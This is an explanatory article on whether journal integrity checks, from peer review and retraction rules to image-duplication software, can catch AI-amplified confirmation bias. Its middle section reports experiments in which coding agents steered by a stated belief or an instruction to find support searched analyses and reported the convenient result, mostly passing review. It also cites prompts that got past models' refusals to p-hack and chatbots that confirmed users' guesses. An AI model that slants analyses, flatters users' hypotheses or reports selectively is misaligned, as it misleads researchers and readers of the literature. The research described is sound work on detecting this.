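# Which research integrity checks can catch AI-induced bias in published papers

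## How papers are checked, and what confirmatory bias is

Research integrity checks are procedures that journals, publishers, universities and outside readers use to find unreliable research. Most of today's checks developed over the past two decades in response to manipulated images, statistical errors and paper mills (businesses that produce fabricated or low-quality manuscripts in bulk and sell authorship on them).

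Confirmatory bias, which predates AI, is the tendency to seek, run, interpret and report analyses that support what one already believes. Researchers can do this without inventing data, and often without noticing. AI-amplified confirmatory bias is the same tendency made stronger, faster or easier to act on because an AI system does the searching, analysing or writing. The resulting paper may contain real data, correct arithmetic and a sensible method, which makes the bias hard to detect with checks designed to find fakes and mistakes.

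### From submission to publication

At the larger publishers, software checks a manuscript before any editor reads it closely. *Safeguarding Scholarly Communication* (2026), a report commissioned by STM, the trade association of scholarly publishers, describes four checkpoints from submission to the years after publication. It draws on interviews with 18 experts at 13 organisations, so it is largely the industry's account of its own work.

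At the first checkpoint, programs check email addresses, author identifiers, references, text and images, and look for signs that several submissions are linked. Staff then interpret what the programs flag. These integrity teams are fairly new. One interviewee recalled joining a team of two or three people in late 2016. Some large publishers now have teams of more than 100 people, while small publishers rely on shared tools and guidance.

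The editor decides whether to reject the manuscript or send it to peer review. *Responsibilities in the Submission and Peer-Review Process*, from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), defines peer review as critical assessment by experts who are usually not part of the editorial staff. The editor doesn't have to follow the reviewers' recommendations, and can reject a paper even after accepting it if concerns about its integrity arise.

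Journals vary a good deal in how much of the underlying work they examine at this stage. ICMJE encourages editors to review the study protocol and any separate statistical analysis plan. Some journals want an independent biostatistician to analyse the data from a clinical trial before they accept the paper. Others ask authors only to state whether outsiders may use the data. If a journal asks only for that statement, reviewers can judge only the analyses that the authors chose to put in the manuscript.

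During review, publishers also watch for attempts to manipulate the review. Once the editor is ready to accept a paper, staff make a last check before telling the authors. They verify that the reviews had substance and look at what changed during revision.

### Complaints, corrections and retractions

After publication, journals rely heavily on readers, university officials and other publishers to write in about problems. Critics also post on PubPeer, a website where people can comment on published papers anonymously. STM reports that some publishers set up alerts for new PubPeer comments. Some of the most active critics are volunteers, known as "sleuths", who search the literature for signs of manipulation and fabrication. Sleuths complain that investigations are slow and their outcomes opaque, while publishers worry about public accusations against authors whom an inquiry may later clear.

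An editor who receives a serious complaint often turns to the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), a membership body that issues guidelines and flowcharts for such cases. Its 106 publisher members account for more than 14,500 journals. Under COPE's *Cooperation between research institutions and journals on research integrity and publication misconduct* (2024), the journal normally asks the authors for a response first. If their answer does not satisfy the editor, the journal asks the authors' university or other employer to investigate. Universities are responsible for their researchers' conduct, and journals for what they publish. Sometimes a national office investigates instead. In that case, COPE wants the office's findings to go to the university, which should then contact the journals.

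According to COPE's *Frequently asked questions from the Facilitation and Integrity Subcommittee*, the subcommittee looks at the process a member journal followed. COPE does not rule on whether a paper is sound. The subcommittee makes recommendations, and COPE's trustees can consider sanctions if the journal does not respond adequately.

The journal has three main ways to amend the record, and Science Editor's *Committee on Publication Ethics Updates Retraction Guidelines* gives short criteria for each:

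- A correction suits a small error that leaves the conclusions standing and involves no misconduct.
- An expression of concern warns readers about significant, credible doubts while the evidence remains inconclusive or an investigation continues.
- A retraction tells readers not to rely on the paper. It requires clear evidence of unreliable findings or of misconduct.

Retraction can be slow. COPE's 2025 guidelines tell editors not to delay a retraction until a university finishes its investigation. In Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*, Andrew Grey, a sleuth at the University of Auckland, welcomed the reduced reliance on universities but said that a notice can still take many months to appear after the decision to retract.

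COPE asks journals to correct or retract unreliable findings whether misconduct or honest error produced them, and ICMJE's *Scientific Misconduct* mentions inappropriate methodology as a possible ground for retraction. An editor could therefore retract a paper that confirmatory bias had distorted, but somebody would first have to show that the finding is unreliable. The most direct evidence would be the analyses that the authors ran and left out, which are usually on their own computers.

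### Fabrication, honest error and selective reporting

Suppose a researcher believes that evening screen use shortens teenagers' sleep, and she has survey data on several thousand teenagers. Inventing sleep records would be fabrication, and altering real ones would be falsification. Accidentally treating every missing answer as zero hours of sleep would be an honest error. If she runs many analyses but publishes only the ones that show the harm she expected, that is selective reporting. The data are real and each calculation may be correct, but readers never learn about the other results.

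A specification is one complete set of analysis choices: outcome, exposure, sample, control variables, model and method of inference. Control variables are other factors, such as family income, that the analysis tries to hold constant. Say the researcher has three measures of sleep, two measures of screen use, three plausible age ranges, four sets of control variables, two statistical models and two ways of calculating uncertainty. That gives 3 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 2 × 2 = 288 specifications. The analysis space is every specification that a researcher could reasonably use to answer one question with one dataset. If all 288 are reasonable, they make up her analysis space, though her paper might present only three or four of them.

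Researchers can do all of this without planning to deceive anyone. *Big little lies* (Stefan and Schönbrodt, 2023) points out that there is usually more than one right way to analyse a dataset, and that motivated reasoning can help researchers find convincing arguments for a choice after they have seen how it affects the result. This is not rare. The paper cites a survey by John and colleagues in which more than 60% of researchers admitted to selectively reporting outcome variables.

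Whether selective reporting counts as misconduct depends on the organisation's definition, and COPE notes that no single definition applies worldwide. Some organisations punish only fabrication, falsification and plagiarism, the three acts that United States federal rules cover, while others include a wider range of unacceptable practices. A university's definition may not cover misleading reporting.

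### How repeated testing produces false findings

In many papers, researchers judge a result by its p-value, the probability of getting data at least as extreme as those observed if there were no real effect and the test's assumptions held. Researchers in many fields call a result "statistically significant" when the p-value is below 0.05. A single test of an effect that does not exist will therefore produce a significant result, a false positive, about one time in 20.

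The trouble starts with repetition. Each test of a nonexistent effect has a 95% chance of correctly finding nothing. For 20 independent tests, the chance that all of them find nothing is 0.95 multiplied by itself 20 times, or about 36%. The chance of at least one false positive is the remainder:

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64

P-hacking means trying specifications until one gives a statistically significant or otherwise wanted result, and reporting that one. A researcher who runs 20 independent tests at the 0.05 threshold has a 64% chance of getting at least one significant result even if none of the effects exist. Researchers can also p-hack toward a null result. For example, someone who hopes to show that screens are harmless can search for a specification whose p-value is above 0.05.

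In *Problems in using p-curve analysis*, Bishop and Thompson (2016) do the same calculation for ten measures and get 40%. They explain that if researchers report all ten results, a competent reviewer can ask for a stricter threshold, but if they report only the significant one, the reviewer doesn't know there is anything to correct. One common correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests, so 20 tests would require a p-value below 0.0025.

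The 64% figure applies only if the tests are independent, and the specifications in one analysis space rarely are. Our sleep researcher uses the same teenagers each time. If those teenagers happen, by chance, to show a link between screens and self-reported sleep, they will probably also show one for sleep recorded by a wristband, so the second test adds little to the risk of a false positive. In the extreme case, 20 identical tests carry the same 5% risk as one. In Bishop and Thompson's simulations, the false-positive rate was around 40% when the outcome variables were uncorrelated. It was around 12% when they correlated at 0.8, which is about the risk from two or three independent tests.

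Correlation reduces the problem without removing it, because researchers can vary several things at once. Stefan and Schönbrodt simulated 12 p-hacking strategies on data that contained no effect:

- Choosing among ten uncorrelated outcome variables raised the false-positive rate to roughly 40%.
- Applying a dozen different rules for excluding outliers raised it to almost 30%.
- Testing the whole sample and then each half of a single two-way split, such as boys and girls, brought it to slightly above 10%.

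For several strategies, including the choice of outcome and the search through subgroups, a larger sample gave no protection.

These simulations assume that researchers do not automate the search and know only a few alternative methods. Stefan and Schönbrodt left out models with every combination of control variables because trying them all would have required automation. Ten optional control variables give 2^10 = 1,024 combinations, far too many for most people to try by hand. An AI agent, meaning a language model that writes and runs code by itself over many steps, can now run them all with a short script. The results of most of those regressions would be strongly correlated, so the risk of a false positive would rise more slowly than the formula for independent tests implies. Still, the published rates describe p-hacking done by hand, and Stefan and Schönbrodt warn that much higher rates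 are possible when researchers push a strategy to its limits.

### Sensitivity, specificity and false alarms

A check that detects a real problem is still of little use if it also flags too many sound papers. Two numbers therefore describe its performance: sensitivity, the share of flawed papers it flags, and specificity, the share of sound papers it does not flag.

Take 1,000 papers, of which 40 are bad, and a check with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity. Both figures sound excellent.

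| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad papers | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| Sound papers | 48 | 912 | 960 |
| Total | 84 | 916 | 1,000 |

The check flags 84 papers, and only 36 of them (43%) are bad. Sound papers outnumber bad ones 24 to one, so wrongly flagging even 5% of them produces more flags than the bad papers do. If only four of the 1,000 papers were bad, the same check would flag about 53, and roughly one flag in 15 would be correct.

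The number of papers published each year makes this worse. STM puts the 2024 world total at 5.7 million articles, reviews and conference papers. If 4% of those were bad, this hypothetical check would wrongly flag about 270,000 papers from that year alone. Publishers told STM's interviewers that a person still has to assess whether a flag points to a real problem, and that managing false positives needs more work.

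Measuring a check's sensitivity requires a set of papers known to be bad, which is hard to assemble for selective reporting. An investigator can often confirm a duplicated image by looking at it, but confirming that a team discarded 200 analyses requires a record of those analyses, which few teams publish.

### The signal that a check needs

Every check depends on some signal, such as a copied patch in a photograph, an average that is impossible for the stated sample size, or a result that differs from the one the authors had planned to report. Confirmatory bias can work entirely through the choice of what to run and what to leave out, so it may produce none of these signals.

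AI tools are already widely used at the stages where researchers make those choices. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, found that nearly half of the scientists they surveyed use some form of AI every day. From a separate sample of 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini, they concluded that scientists use language models mainly for general analysis, coding and preparing manuscripts. The survey covered 637 scientists from online panels, which may overrepresent frequent users, as Hall (2026) cautions in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*. It did not measure how often the use of AI is biased. An existing check can catch confirmatory bias only if the bias leaves the signal that the check needs, and that signal may be missing when an AI agent has run the analyses and written the paper.

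## Experiments in which AI analysts found what they were told to believe

Unlike most human researchers, an AI agent can record every analysis it discards, and a research team can run the same agent many times on the same data while changing only the prompt. In 2026 several teams did this to test whether an agent's findings shift toward a belief or goal stated in the prompt. Stating a belief produced opposing findings in one experiment and made little difference in two others. Telling the agent to look for supporting evidence usually had a larger effect.

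### Opposing beliefs, same data

Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, took four questions on which published studies disagree:

- Does immigration affect public support for the welfare state?
- Does coffee affect health?
- Does social media affect teenagers' mental health?
- Does the ratio of two groups of gut bacteria affect body mass index?

The analysis of each question used one existing dataset, such as a survey of about 51,000 US high school students for the question on social media. The analyst was Claude Code, a coding agent made by Anthropic.

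The researchers wrote two short descriptions of a scientist for each question and gave each agent one of them. On immigration, one scientist wanted much tougher laws and thought immigration undermines support for redistribution. The other wanted looser laws and thought immigration may even increase support for social programmes. Both prompts ended with the same instruction to analyse the data rigorously, and neither asked for a particular result or told the agent to p-hack.

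Each agent then fitted ten specifications in each of ten rounds, and it could see all its earlier results when it chose the next ten. It then selected one of the 100 as its main finding. With 20 agents for each belief, the four questions produced 160 reports drawn from 16,000 specifications.

On all four questions, the two groups of agents' conclusions differed in the direction of their assigned beliefs. The immigration question also allowed a comparison with people, because 42 research teams with a stated position on immigration had already analysed the same survey data. The teams and the agents estimated how much support for welfare changes when the immigrant share of the population rises by one percentage point. The estimates of the pro- and anti-immigration teams differed by 2.8 percentage points on average. The two groups of agents differed by 2.0 points, or 72% of the human gap.

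This experiment gives clearer evidence that the stated belief caused the gap, because the agents differed only in their prompts, while the human teams may have differed in training or method as well as in politics.

Miao and colleagues also shuffled the immigration figures at random among countries and survey years, which broke any real link with attitudes to welfare. The opposing prompts still produced a gap of 0.008. In other tests, similar gaps appeared when the researchers switched to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and when they fixed the outcome and the immigration measure in advance.

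The agents disagreed even more strongly about statistical significance. A z-statistic is an estimate divided by its standard error, and values above about 2 or below about -2 are significant at the 0.05 threshold. The average z-statistics of the two groups of agents differed by 5.7, compared with 0.6 for the human teams. A reader with one report from each group would see two contradictory findings that both look secure.

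### Exploration and selection

Because the agents logged everything, Miao and colleagues could trace how the gap between agents with opposing beliefs developed. In the first round, these agents got nearly identical results on all four questions. The gap widened round by round as they used their earlier results to decide what to try next. It widened again at the end, when each agent selected a specification whose result was closer to its assigned belief than its tenth-round average. Both the search and the final selection contributed substantially to the gap.

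The agents' notes show how this can happen without an obviously bad decision. Two agents ran almost the same simple regression and found that more immigration went with slightly less support for welfare. The agent with the anti-immigration prompt accepted this result and recorded it as a consistent negative effect. The other agent noted that differences between countries could distort the comparison, and added controls that isolate changes within each country. A competent statistician could defend adding those controls, but the agent did so after seeing a result that conflicted with the belief in its prompt.

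The choice of immigration measure followed a similar pattern. Specifications that used the number of immigrants already living in a country mostly gave negative results, while those that used recent arrivals tended to give positive ones. Agents with the pro-immigration prompt used recent arrivals more often, and the existing immigrant population less often, than agents with the opposite prompt.

Publishing all 100 specifications would therefore expose only part of the bias. Readers could see that the reported result was unusual among the 100, but the 100 results as a group would already be biased toward the belief.

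### Most reports passed review

To test whether a reviewer would have noticed the bias, Miao and colleagues had Codex check all 160 reports for any error serious enough to make the estimate untrustworthy. It passed 137 (86%), and the gaps between beliefs described above come only from those reports.

People with PhD-level training in statistics or related fields reviewed a random sample of 40 reports. Each report had three reviewers, who didn't know that an AI agent had produced it or which belief the agent had been given. For 31 of the 40 reports (78%), at least two of the three reviewers gave a pass.

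Some of this success reflects how the review worked. Before it began, another AI agent checked each final script and repaired any faulty statistical inference. Reviewers then read a structured summary of the chosen specification (its outcome, exposure, sample, controls, model and method of inference), whereas a journal reviewer sees a whole manuscript and can ask for further analyses. The human reviewers also disagreed fairly often. Their agreement was 0.30 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the average individual reviewer passed 69% of the reports.

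A stricter reviewer might well have rejected more of the analyses, but that would not have separated those prompted with one belief from those prompted with the other, because the AI reviewer's pass rates did not differ significantly between opposing prompts on any of the four questions. The reviewers judged whether a single specification was reasonable, and in most cases it was, but they could not see how the agent had arrived at it.

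### A belief that changed little and an instruction that changed the verdict

Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) studied the same immigration question with data from the same international survey in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, and found that a stated belief had almost no effect. They ran Claude Code and Codex 20 times each under three prompts. The first was neutral. The second added a sentence describing the agent as a social scientist who believes that immigration strongly reduces support for social policy and therefore favours tougher immigration laws. The third stated no belief but told the agent to explore defensible approaches and select the results closest to the hypothesis that immigration reduces support.

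Every run produced a written plan, code, a table of estimates and a conclusion. Alizadeh and colleagues could therefore examine the estimates separately from the verdict, the agent's statement on whether the evidence supported the hypothesis.

| Prompt | Claude Code runs that supported the hypothesis | Codex runs that supported the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Stated belief | 5 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
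| Instruction to seek support | 18 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

With the stated belief, the average estimate for both agents moved slightly away from that belief, from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations. The small rise in supportive verdicts could easily be due to chance.

Instructing the agents to seek support raised Claude Code's share of supportive verdicts from 10% to 90% but barely changed Codex's. Claude Code mostly found similar estimates and described them differently. The share of its estimates that were negative and statistically significant rose from 18.7% to 26.0%, a difference within the margin of error.

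Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the flip mainly to missing decision rules. Under the neutral prompt, 11 of Claude Code's 20 plans stated in advance what would count as support, for example that at least four of six estimates must be negative and significant. Eight plans did so under the instruction to seek support.

Their own counts suggest that this is only part of the explanation, because writing down a rule did not prevent verdicts from changing with the instruction. None of the neutral runs with a rule supported the hypothesis. Of the 20 runs told to seek support, 18 supported it. Only 12 of the 20 lacked a rule, so at least six of the eight runs with a rule must have supported the hypothesis.

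An attentive reader may catch this kind of distortion when a paper reports all its estimates, most of them not significant, and still concludes that the evidence supports the hypothesis. The reports in the experiment by Miao and colleagues contained no such contradiction, because the agent had selected the estimate itself.

### Why the two experiments disagree

The two teams worked on the same question, but their designs differed in ways that could account for the results.

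| | Miao and colleagues | Alizadeh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in the prompt | A paragraph, with a reminder in every round | One sentence at the start |
| Comparison | Two opposing beliefs | One belief and a neutral prompt |
| Course of the work | Ten rounds, each building on earlier results | A written plan, then the analysis |
| Result measured | The one specification the agent selected | The average of all estimates, and the verdict |
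| Language models | Claude Sonnet 4.6, with GPT-5.4 as a check | Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 |

Comparing a slanted prompt with a neutral one instead of with its opposite could by itself roughly halve the measured effect. If a pro-immigration prompt raises estimates about as much as an anti-immigration prompt lowers them, the gap between the two is about twice the gap between either one and neutral.

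Averaging also hides selection. In the experiment by Alizadeh and colleagues, Claude Code fitted about 53 models per run under the neutral prompt. If an agent with a stated belief had favoured one convenient estimate among 53, the average would hardly have moved. But this cannot be the full explanation, because Miao and colleagues found that the averages diverged before the agents selected anything.

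Working in rounds may explain that drift, because agents with opposing beliefs started with nearly the same results and diverged only as they reacted to what they found. An agent that writes a plan and then carries it out has fewer chances to react to its results.

Besides stating a belief, the prompts in the ten-round experiment encouraged the agent to trust its own judgement about which findings were most credible and important, and every round began with an instruction to recall its perspective. Miao and colleagues correctly describe the belief as the only difference between the agents, but every agent was also repeatedly encouraged to use its belief.

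Nobody has yet varied these features one at a time, so the explanation is still a guess. The two results are compatible if stating a belief in one sentence has little effect by itself, but repeating it in the prompt throughout a long search for one headline number has a large effect. A researcher who spends an afternoon repeatedly asking an agent for new versions of an analysis is probably closer to the ten-round design.

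### Asking for a particular result

Other experiments varied how strongly the prompt steered the AI analyst toward a conclusion. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) ran 4,946 analyses with four language models. The datasets concerned red cards in football, a trial of AI-assisted programming, and television news and political views. Some prompts were neutral, others called the hypothesis plausible or implausible, and the two most forceful told the agent to search for specifications that supported it.

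The share of runs that declared the hypothesis supported differed between the most sceptical and most confirmation-seeking prompts by 34 percentage points for television news and 66 for programming. Results differed modestly among prompts that only expressed an expectation, which fits the finding by Alizadeh and colleagues that a brief statement of belief has little effect.

A separate AI auditor read the full transcript of every run, including the code and intermediate results, and passed 3,303 of the 4,946. It rejected more than half of the runs with confirmation-seeking prompts and between 21% and 23% of the others. Bertran and colleagues report that the audit narrowed the difference between prompts but did not eliminate it. They do not specify whether the range of 34 to 66 points covers all the runs or only those that passed, so it may not represent the gap among sound analyses.

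The auditor could see the discarded analyses in the transcript, whereas the reviewers in the ten-round experiment saw only a summary of the final specification. The bias was also easier to detect because the confirmation-seeking prompts contained explicit instructions to run a one-sided search.

AI models sometimes refuse a blunt request to p-hack. *Do Claude Code and Codex p-hack?*, a 2026 working paper by Asher and colleagues, examines the limits of such refusals in 640 runs on four null results (findings of no clear effect). According to the summary by Miao and colleagues, ordinary or directional wording shifted estimates only modestly, but explicit prompts that got past the models' safeguards inflated them. So refusals may stop a careless request, but they offer little protection against a determined user.

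In most of these experiments, nobody knows the true answer, so the researchers can show that agents disagree but not which of them are wrong. Allen and Peterson (2026) avoided this problem in *Intelligence Without Integrity* by simulating prices for 50 hospitals, some of which merged, and building in an average price rise of 4.17% by the end of the period. They gave the data to 14 language models with three prompts. One asked the model to determine the effect of a merger. The other two began with "I want to show" and asked it to demonstrate either that prices had risen or that they had not. The experiment had 2,160 runs, including those on a version of the data relabelled to be about shops.

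The models that were most accurate under the neutral prompt were often the most easily influenced by what the user wanted to find. Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4 all gave much smaller estimates when the user wanted to show that prices had not risen.

Allen and Peterson's measure may exaggerate the pattern. They divided each model's change by its neutral estimate, so a fall from 2% to zero counts as a 100% drop, while a fall from 20% to 18% counts as a 10% drop. Accurate models had small neutral estimates. But a separate score for the quality of the whole analysis also fell most for the leading models, so the arithmetic is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. At the least, the results give no reason to expect a more capable model to resist a user's wishes.

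### What agreement does to the user

In all these experiments the agent worked alone, but in ordinary use a person reads the output and decides what to ask next. Language models tend to agree with their users (sycophancy), which could strengthen a user's belief before the main analysis begins.

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, tested this on 557 people recruited online. They had to discover the rule behind the numbers 2-4-6. Most people first guess something like "even numbers that go up by two", but the rule was only that all three numbers are even. In each of three rounds, participants stated a guess and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. Between rounds, a chatbot gave them another sequence that obeyed the rule. The researchers varied how the chatbot chose that sequence.

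| How the chatbot picked sequences | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At random from even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| No instruction on how to pick | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

The chatbot in the last row was GPT-5.1 with its normal behaviour. People who used it did about as badly as those whose chatbot was told to confirm their guesses, and they also became more confident. In a fifth group, whose chatbot was told to praise the participant's thinking, 11.8% found the rule.

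Batista and Griffiths argue that this can happen even to a perfectly rational person. A simplified example shows why. Suppose only two rules are possible, "even numbers that go up by two" and "any even numbers", and someone considers them equally likely. Suppose also that one in five sequences of even numbers happens to go up by two. She guesses the narrow rule, and the chatbot picks 8-10-12 to fit. That kind of sequence is certain under the narrow rule but has only a 20% chance under the broad one, so her confidence in the narrow rule should rise from 50% to 83%:

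(0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2) ≈ 0.83

A second sequence of the same kind raises her confidence in her guess to 96%. Her arithmetic is correct, but she has assumed that the sequences are random draws. The chatbot would have picked the same ones whichever rule was true, so they gave her no evidence for either. If the broad rule is true, a random sequence would have ruled out her guess four times in five.

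The two researchers prove a general version of this result. Take many people who start with the same beliefs, and let each name a hypothesis with a probability equal to their belief in it. If the chatbot then draws its examples from whatever hypothesis each person named, the average belief across the group stays exactly where it began:

E[p(h | d₀, d₁)] = p(h | d₀)

Here h is any hypothesis, d₀ is the original evidence and d₁ is the chatbot's example. In the simplified case, half the group names the narrow rule and ends at 83%. The other half names the broad rule, and one fifth of them receive a sequence that goes up by two and also end at 83%, while the rest drop to zero. The group average is 0.5 × 0.83 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.83, which is still about 50%, so individuals become surer of their guesses while the group as a whole gets no closer to the truth.

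The experiment is better evidence for this mechanism than for any particular figure. The comparison between random sequences and the ordinary chatbot was exploratory, as the researchers had not registered it in advance. They had registered a comparison of discovery rates between confirming and contradicting sequences, but the difference was not statistically significant. In the random group, 16.1% of participants gave no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% of those who received confirming sequences, so the groups may have differed by the end. The task was also a puzzle with nothing at stake, which the median participant finished in 5.4 minutes.

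Still, the problem closely resembles selective reporting. Every sequence was a true example of the rule, but the participants went wrong because of which ones they saw. A scientist who asks an agent for evidence on her hypothesis could receive accurate results chosen in the same way and become more certain than the data justify.

### How often this happens is unknown

None of these experiments measures how often AI amplifies confirmation bias in real research. The researchers wrote the prompts, and nobody has established how many scientists state their beliefs to an agent, ask it to find support, or report only the most convenient result.

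Surveys of AI use give a rough idea of how many researchers could bias an analysis this way. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) reports a survey of 1,260 social scientists conducted in February and March 2026. Of the respondents, 81% had tried AI chatbots in their research, mostly to write code and edit prose, but only 20% had adopted coding agents. Using an agent is not evidence of bias, and some researchers may use one to test their conclusions more thoroughly than they could by hand.

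It is also unclear whether having a researcher work with the agent makes the problem better or worse. An experienced researcher might ask why an agent has changed the outcome variable three times, or might stop asking as soon as the result looks right. Miao and colleagues leave this combination of human and AI judgement to future work. Measuring its effect would require full session logs from ordinary projects, including prompts, code, intermediate results and discarded analyses.

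### The test paper

The rate of AI-induced bias in published papers is unknown, so the practical question is whether existing checks would catch a clear case. The test paper is a hypothetical example of such a case.

Suppose a researcher writing a paper believes that evening screen use shortens teenagers' sleep. She downloads public survey data and asks an AI agent to analyse it, telling the agent what she expects to find. The agent fits 100 specifications in about 15 minutes for about $1.68, the time and cost that Miao and colleagues recorded for a typical run. Some of the results show shorter sleep, some show no clear difference, and a few show longer sleep.

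The author reports one specification that fits her belief and does not mention the other 99. The survey data are real, the code runs, the arithmetic is right, and a competent statistician could defend every choice in the analysis. The published article would be the same whether she compared all 100 results and picked the one she liked or accepted the AI agent's recommendation without opening the rest.

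## Screening for manipulated images

Image screening looks for photographs that authors have copied, altered or generated. Journals use it mainly in biology and medicine, where a photograph is often the data.

Many of the cases involve western blots, which are laboratory tests that show particular proteins as dark bands in parallel columns called lanes. A darker band generally means more protein, so someone who pastes a band from one lane into another has invented a result.

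### Manual checks at the Journal of Cell Biology

The *Journal of Cell Biology* was among the first journals to screen images routinely. According to Tompa, in *Finding the false*, the idea arose in 2002, soon after the journal had moved to electronic submission. Its managing editor, Mike Rossner, was reformatting unusable PowerPoint images from a manuscript when he discovered that some had been altered.

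Rossner (2002), in *Figure manipulation*, explained that reviewers could miss such changes because most of them printed the electronic file and read it on paper, which hid many manipulations that were visible on a screen. The journal therefore asked specialists to inspect the image files of every accepted paper. They adjusted the brightness and contrast in Photoshop, which can reveal the edges of a pasted piece. If something looked wrong, the authors had to submit their original data. Authors could brighten a whole image, but not just one part.

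Rossner (2007), in *Hwang case review committee misses the mark*, later tried the method on the fraudulent stem cell research of Woo Suk Hwang. One figure in a 2005 paper in *Science* purported to show four different cell lines, but when Rossner adjusted the tones, two of the pictures proved identical. The editor-in-chief of *Science* said that screening would not have caught any problem in Hwang's manuscripts. Rossner disagreed, but conceded that Hwang's team could have blamed a clerical error and that the paper might still have appeared.

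Few journals screened every paper at that time. Many had copied the *Journal of Cell Biology*'s standards into their instructions for authors without checking whether anyone followed them, and *Nature* had only recently begun to screen one paper per issue.

### How software finds a copied image

Even a careful screener will rarely recognise an image that comes from another paper. She would need to have seen the original and remember it, as Wright and De la Rosa (2022) point out in *Ensuring image integrity in the digital age*. Software can search for these copies, which matter partly because paper mills reuse images.

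Bucci (2018), in *Automatic detection of image manipulations in the biomedical literature*, describes an early automated system in enough detail to follow:

1. A program converts each page of the paper into an image.
2. It finds the separate panels, such as a photograph of one blot, and cuts them out. It discards logos, formulas and other small graphics.
3. On each blot, it picks out the bands and pairs those of similar size. It lays one band over the other, allowing for small shifts, a half-turn and a mirror image, and subtracts one from the other pixel by pixel. If the remaining difference is less than 2% of the bands' average area, it flags the pair.
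4. It compares whole panels within and between papers and flags those that are at least 95% similar, even if someone has stretched, flipped or brightened one of them.
5. An expert examines whatever the program has flagged.

Cropping makes the fourth step harder, because two crops of one photograph may overlap only at a corner. Software can handle this by matching small distinctive details, such as a speck or an oddly shaped cell, and checking whether they have the same arrangement in both pictures.

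Bucci ran the system on 1,364 randomly chosen open-access papers. One computer processed their 4,778 images in about half an hour, and 78 papers (5.7%) contained a suspected manipulation. Nobody had discussed any of the 78 on PubPeer.

Publishers now buy this kind of software, including two widely used products, Imagetwin and Proofig. *Science* and its sister journals previously checked images by hand but adopted Proofig in early 2024. Cosmos' *Science journals will use AI to find image fraud* reports that most authors the journals questioned during a trial gave satisfactory answers, while some papers did not proceed. Hansen (2026), in *Proofig AI Joins the Silverchair Universe*, announced in November that Proofig was coming to ScholarOne Manuscripts, which journals use to receive and manage submissions.

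The software still misses some duplicated images. In *High prevalence of articles with image-related problems in animal studies*, Aquarius, van de Voort and colleagues (2025) used Imagetwin on 608 papers while its database grew from 50 million to about 75 million images. They found some duplications by eye that the program had not flagged. They also warn that scanning a whole PDF can miss a match that scanning a single high-resolution figure finds, and vice versa.

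Initial image screening often produces false alarms, even when people do it. In *Scaling up image screening for Reviewed Preprints*, Chan reports that staff at the journal eLife compared 300 submissions from its older and newer publishing models. They initially flagged 28% of papers under the old model and 32% under the new one, but needed to follow up with editors or authors on only 17% and 5%. Chan suggests that lower image resolution may explain part of the difference between the models.

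### One paper in 25

The usual baseline for image duplication comes from a search by eye. In *The Prevalence of Inappropriate Image Duplication in Biomedical Research Publications*, Bik, Casadevall and Fang (2016) examined 20,621 papers containing the term "Western blot", published in 40 journals from 1995 to 2014. Elisabeth Bik screened every paper, then her two co-authors independently reviewed each suspected case. All three had to agree for a paper to count, and 782 papers (3.8%) met that standard.

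| Type of duplication | Papers | Share of the 782 |
|---|---|---|
| The same image stands for two different experiments | 230 | 29% |
| Two images overlap after a shift, rotation or flip | 356 | 46% |
| Someone has copied bands, cells or other parts within or between images | 196 | 25% |

Bik and colleagues could not establish what any author intended. They thought simple duplications were the most likely to be honest mistakes, since an author can easily insert the wrong file. They considered misconduct somewhat more likely in the other two groups, because rotating an image or copying part of it takes deliberate effort.

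Authors with one problem paper often had more. The three researchers checked 2,425 other papers by people who had been first or last author on a problem paper and found duplications in 11.1%, almost three times the original rate.

The rate also varied between journals, from 0.3% at the *Journal of Cell Biology* to 12.4% at the *International Journal of Oncology*. The *Journal of Cell Biology* had checked every accepted paper for years, which suggests that screening helps. Other explanations are possible, because authors with doubtful images may have avoided a journal known for its checks, and papers in some journals may contain fewer images.

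The 3.8% is probably an underestimate. The search covered only duplications within a single paper and left out bar charts and line graphs, and nobody knows how many duplications Bik missed.

### The microbiology society's pilot

*ASM incorporates Imagetwin to address image duplication and preserve scientific accuracy* (Chaturvedi, Hibbard and colleagues, 2025) describes in unusual detail what happened when the American Society for Microbiology (ASM) added software to screen for duplicated images. ASM already checked accepted manuscripts for other kinds of image manipulation. From March 2023 to March 2024, its 15 journals also ran Imagetwin on accepted manuscripts with suitable images.

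A specialist inspected each pair of images that the program flagged, then overlaid the two images in Photoshop and subtracted one from the other. Identical areas turn completely black. The society's ethics team contacted the authors only if a duplication had passed all three stages.

| Result | Manuscripts |
|---|---|
| Screened | 2,627 |
| Image concern of any kind | 410 |
| Duplicated image | 248 |
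| Pieces of an image joined without saying so | 125 |
| Only part of an image enhanced | 37 |
| Referred to editors for a decision | 12 |
| Acceptance revoked | 6 |

Most of the duplications had innocent explanations. Authors had left a placeholder image in a figure, mislabelled a folder, or reused a control image from a large experiment without mentioning it. They could usually replace the image or explain the reuse in the caption. Editors revoked acceptance for about one in 68 of the manuscripts with concerns, because the authors could not give a satisfactory explanation or produce the original data.

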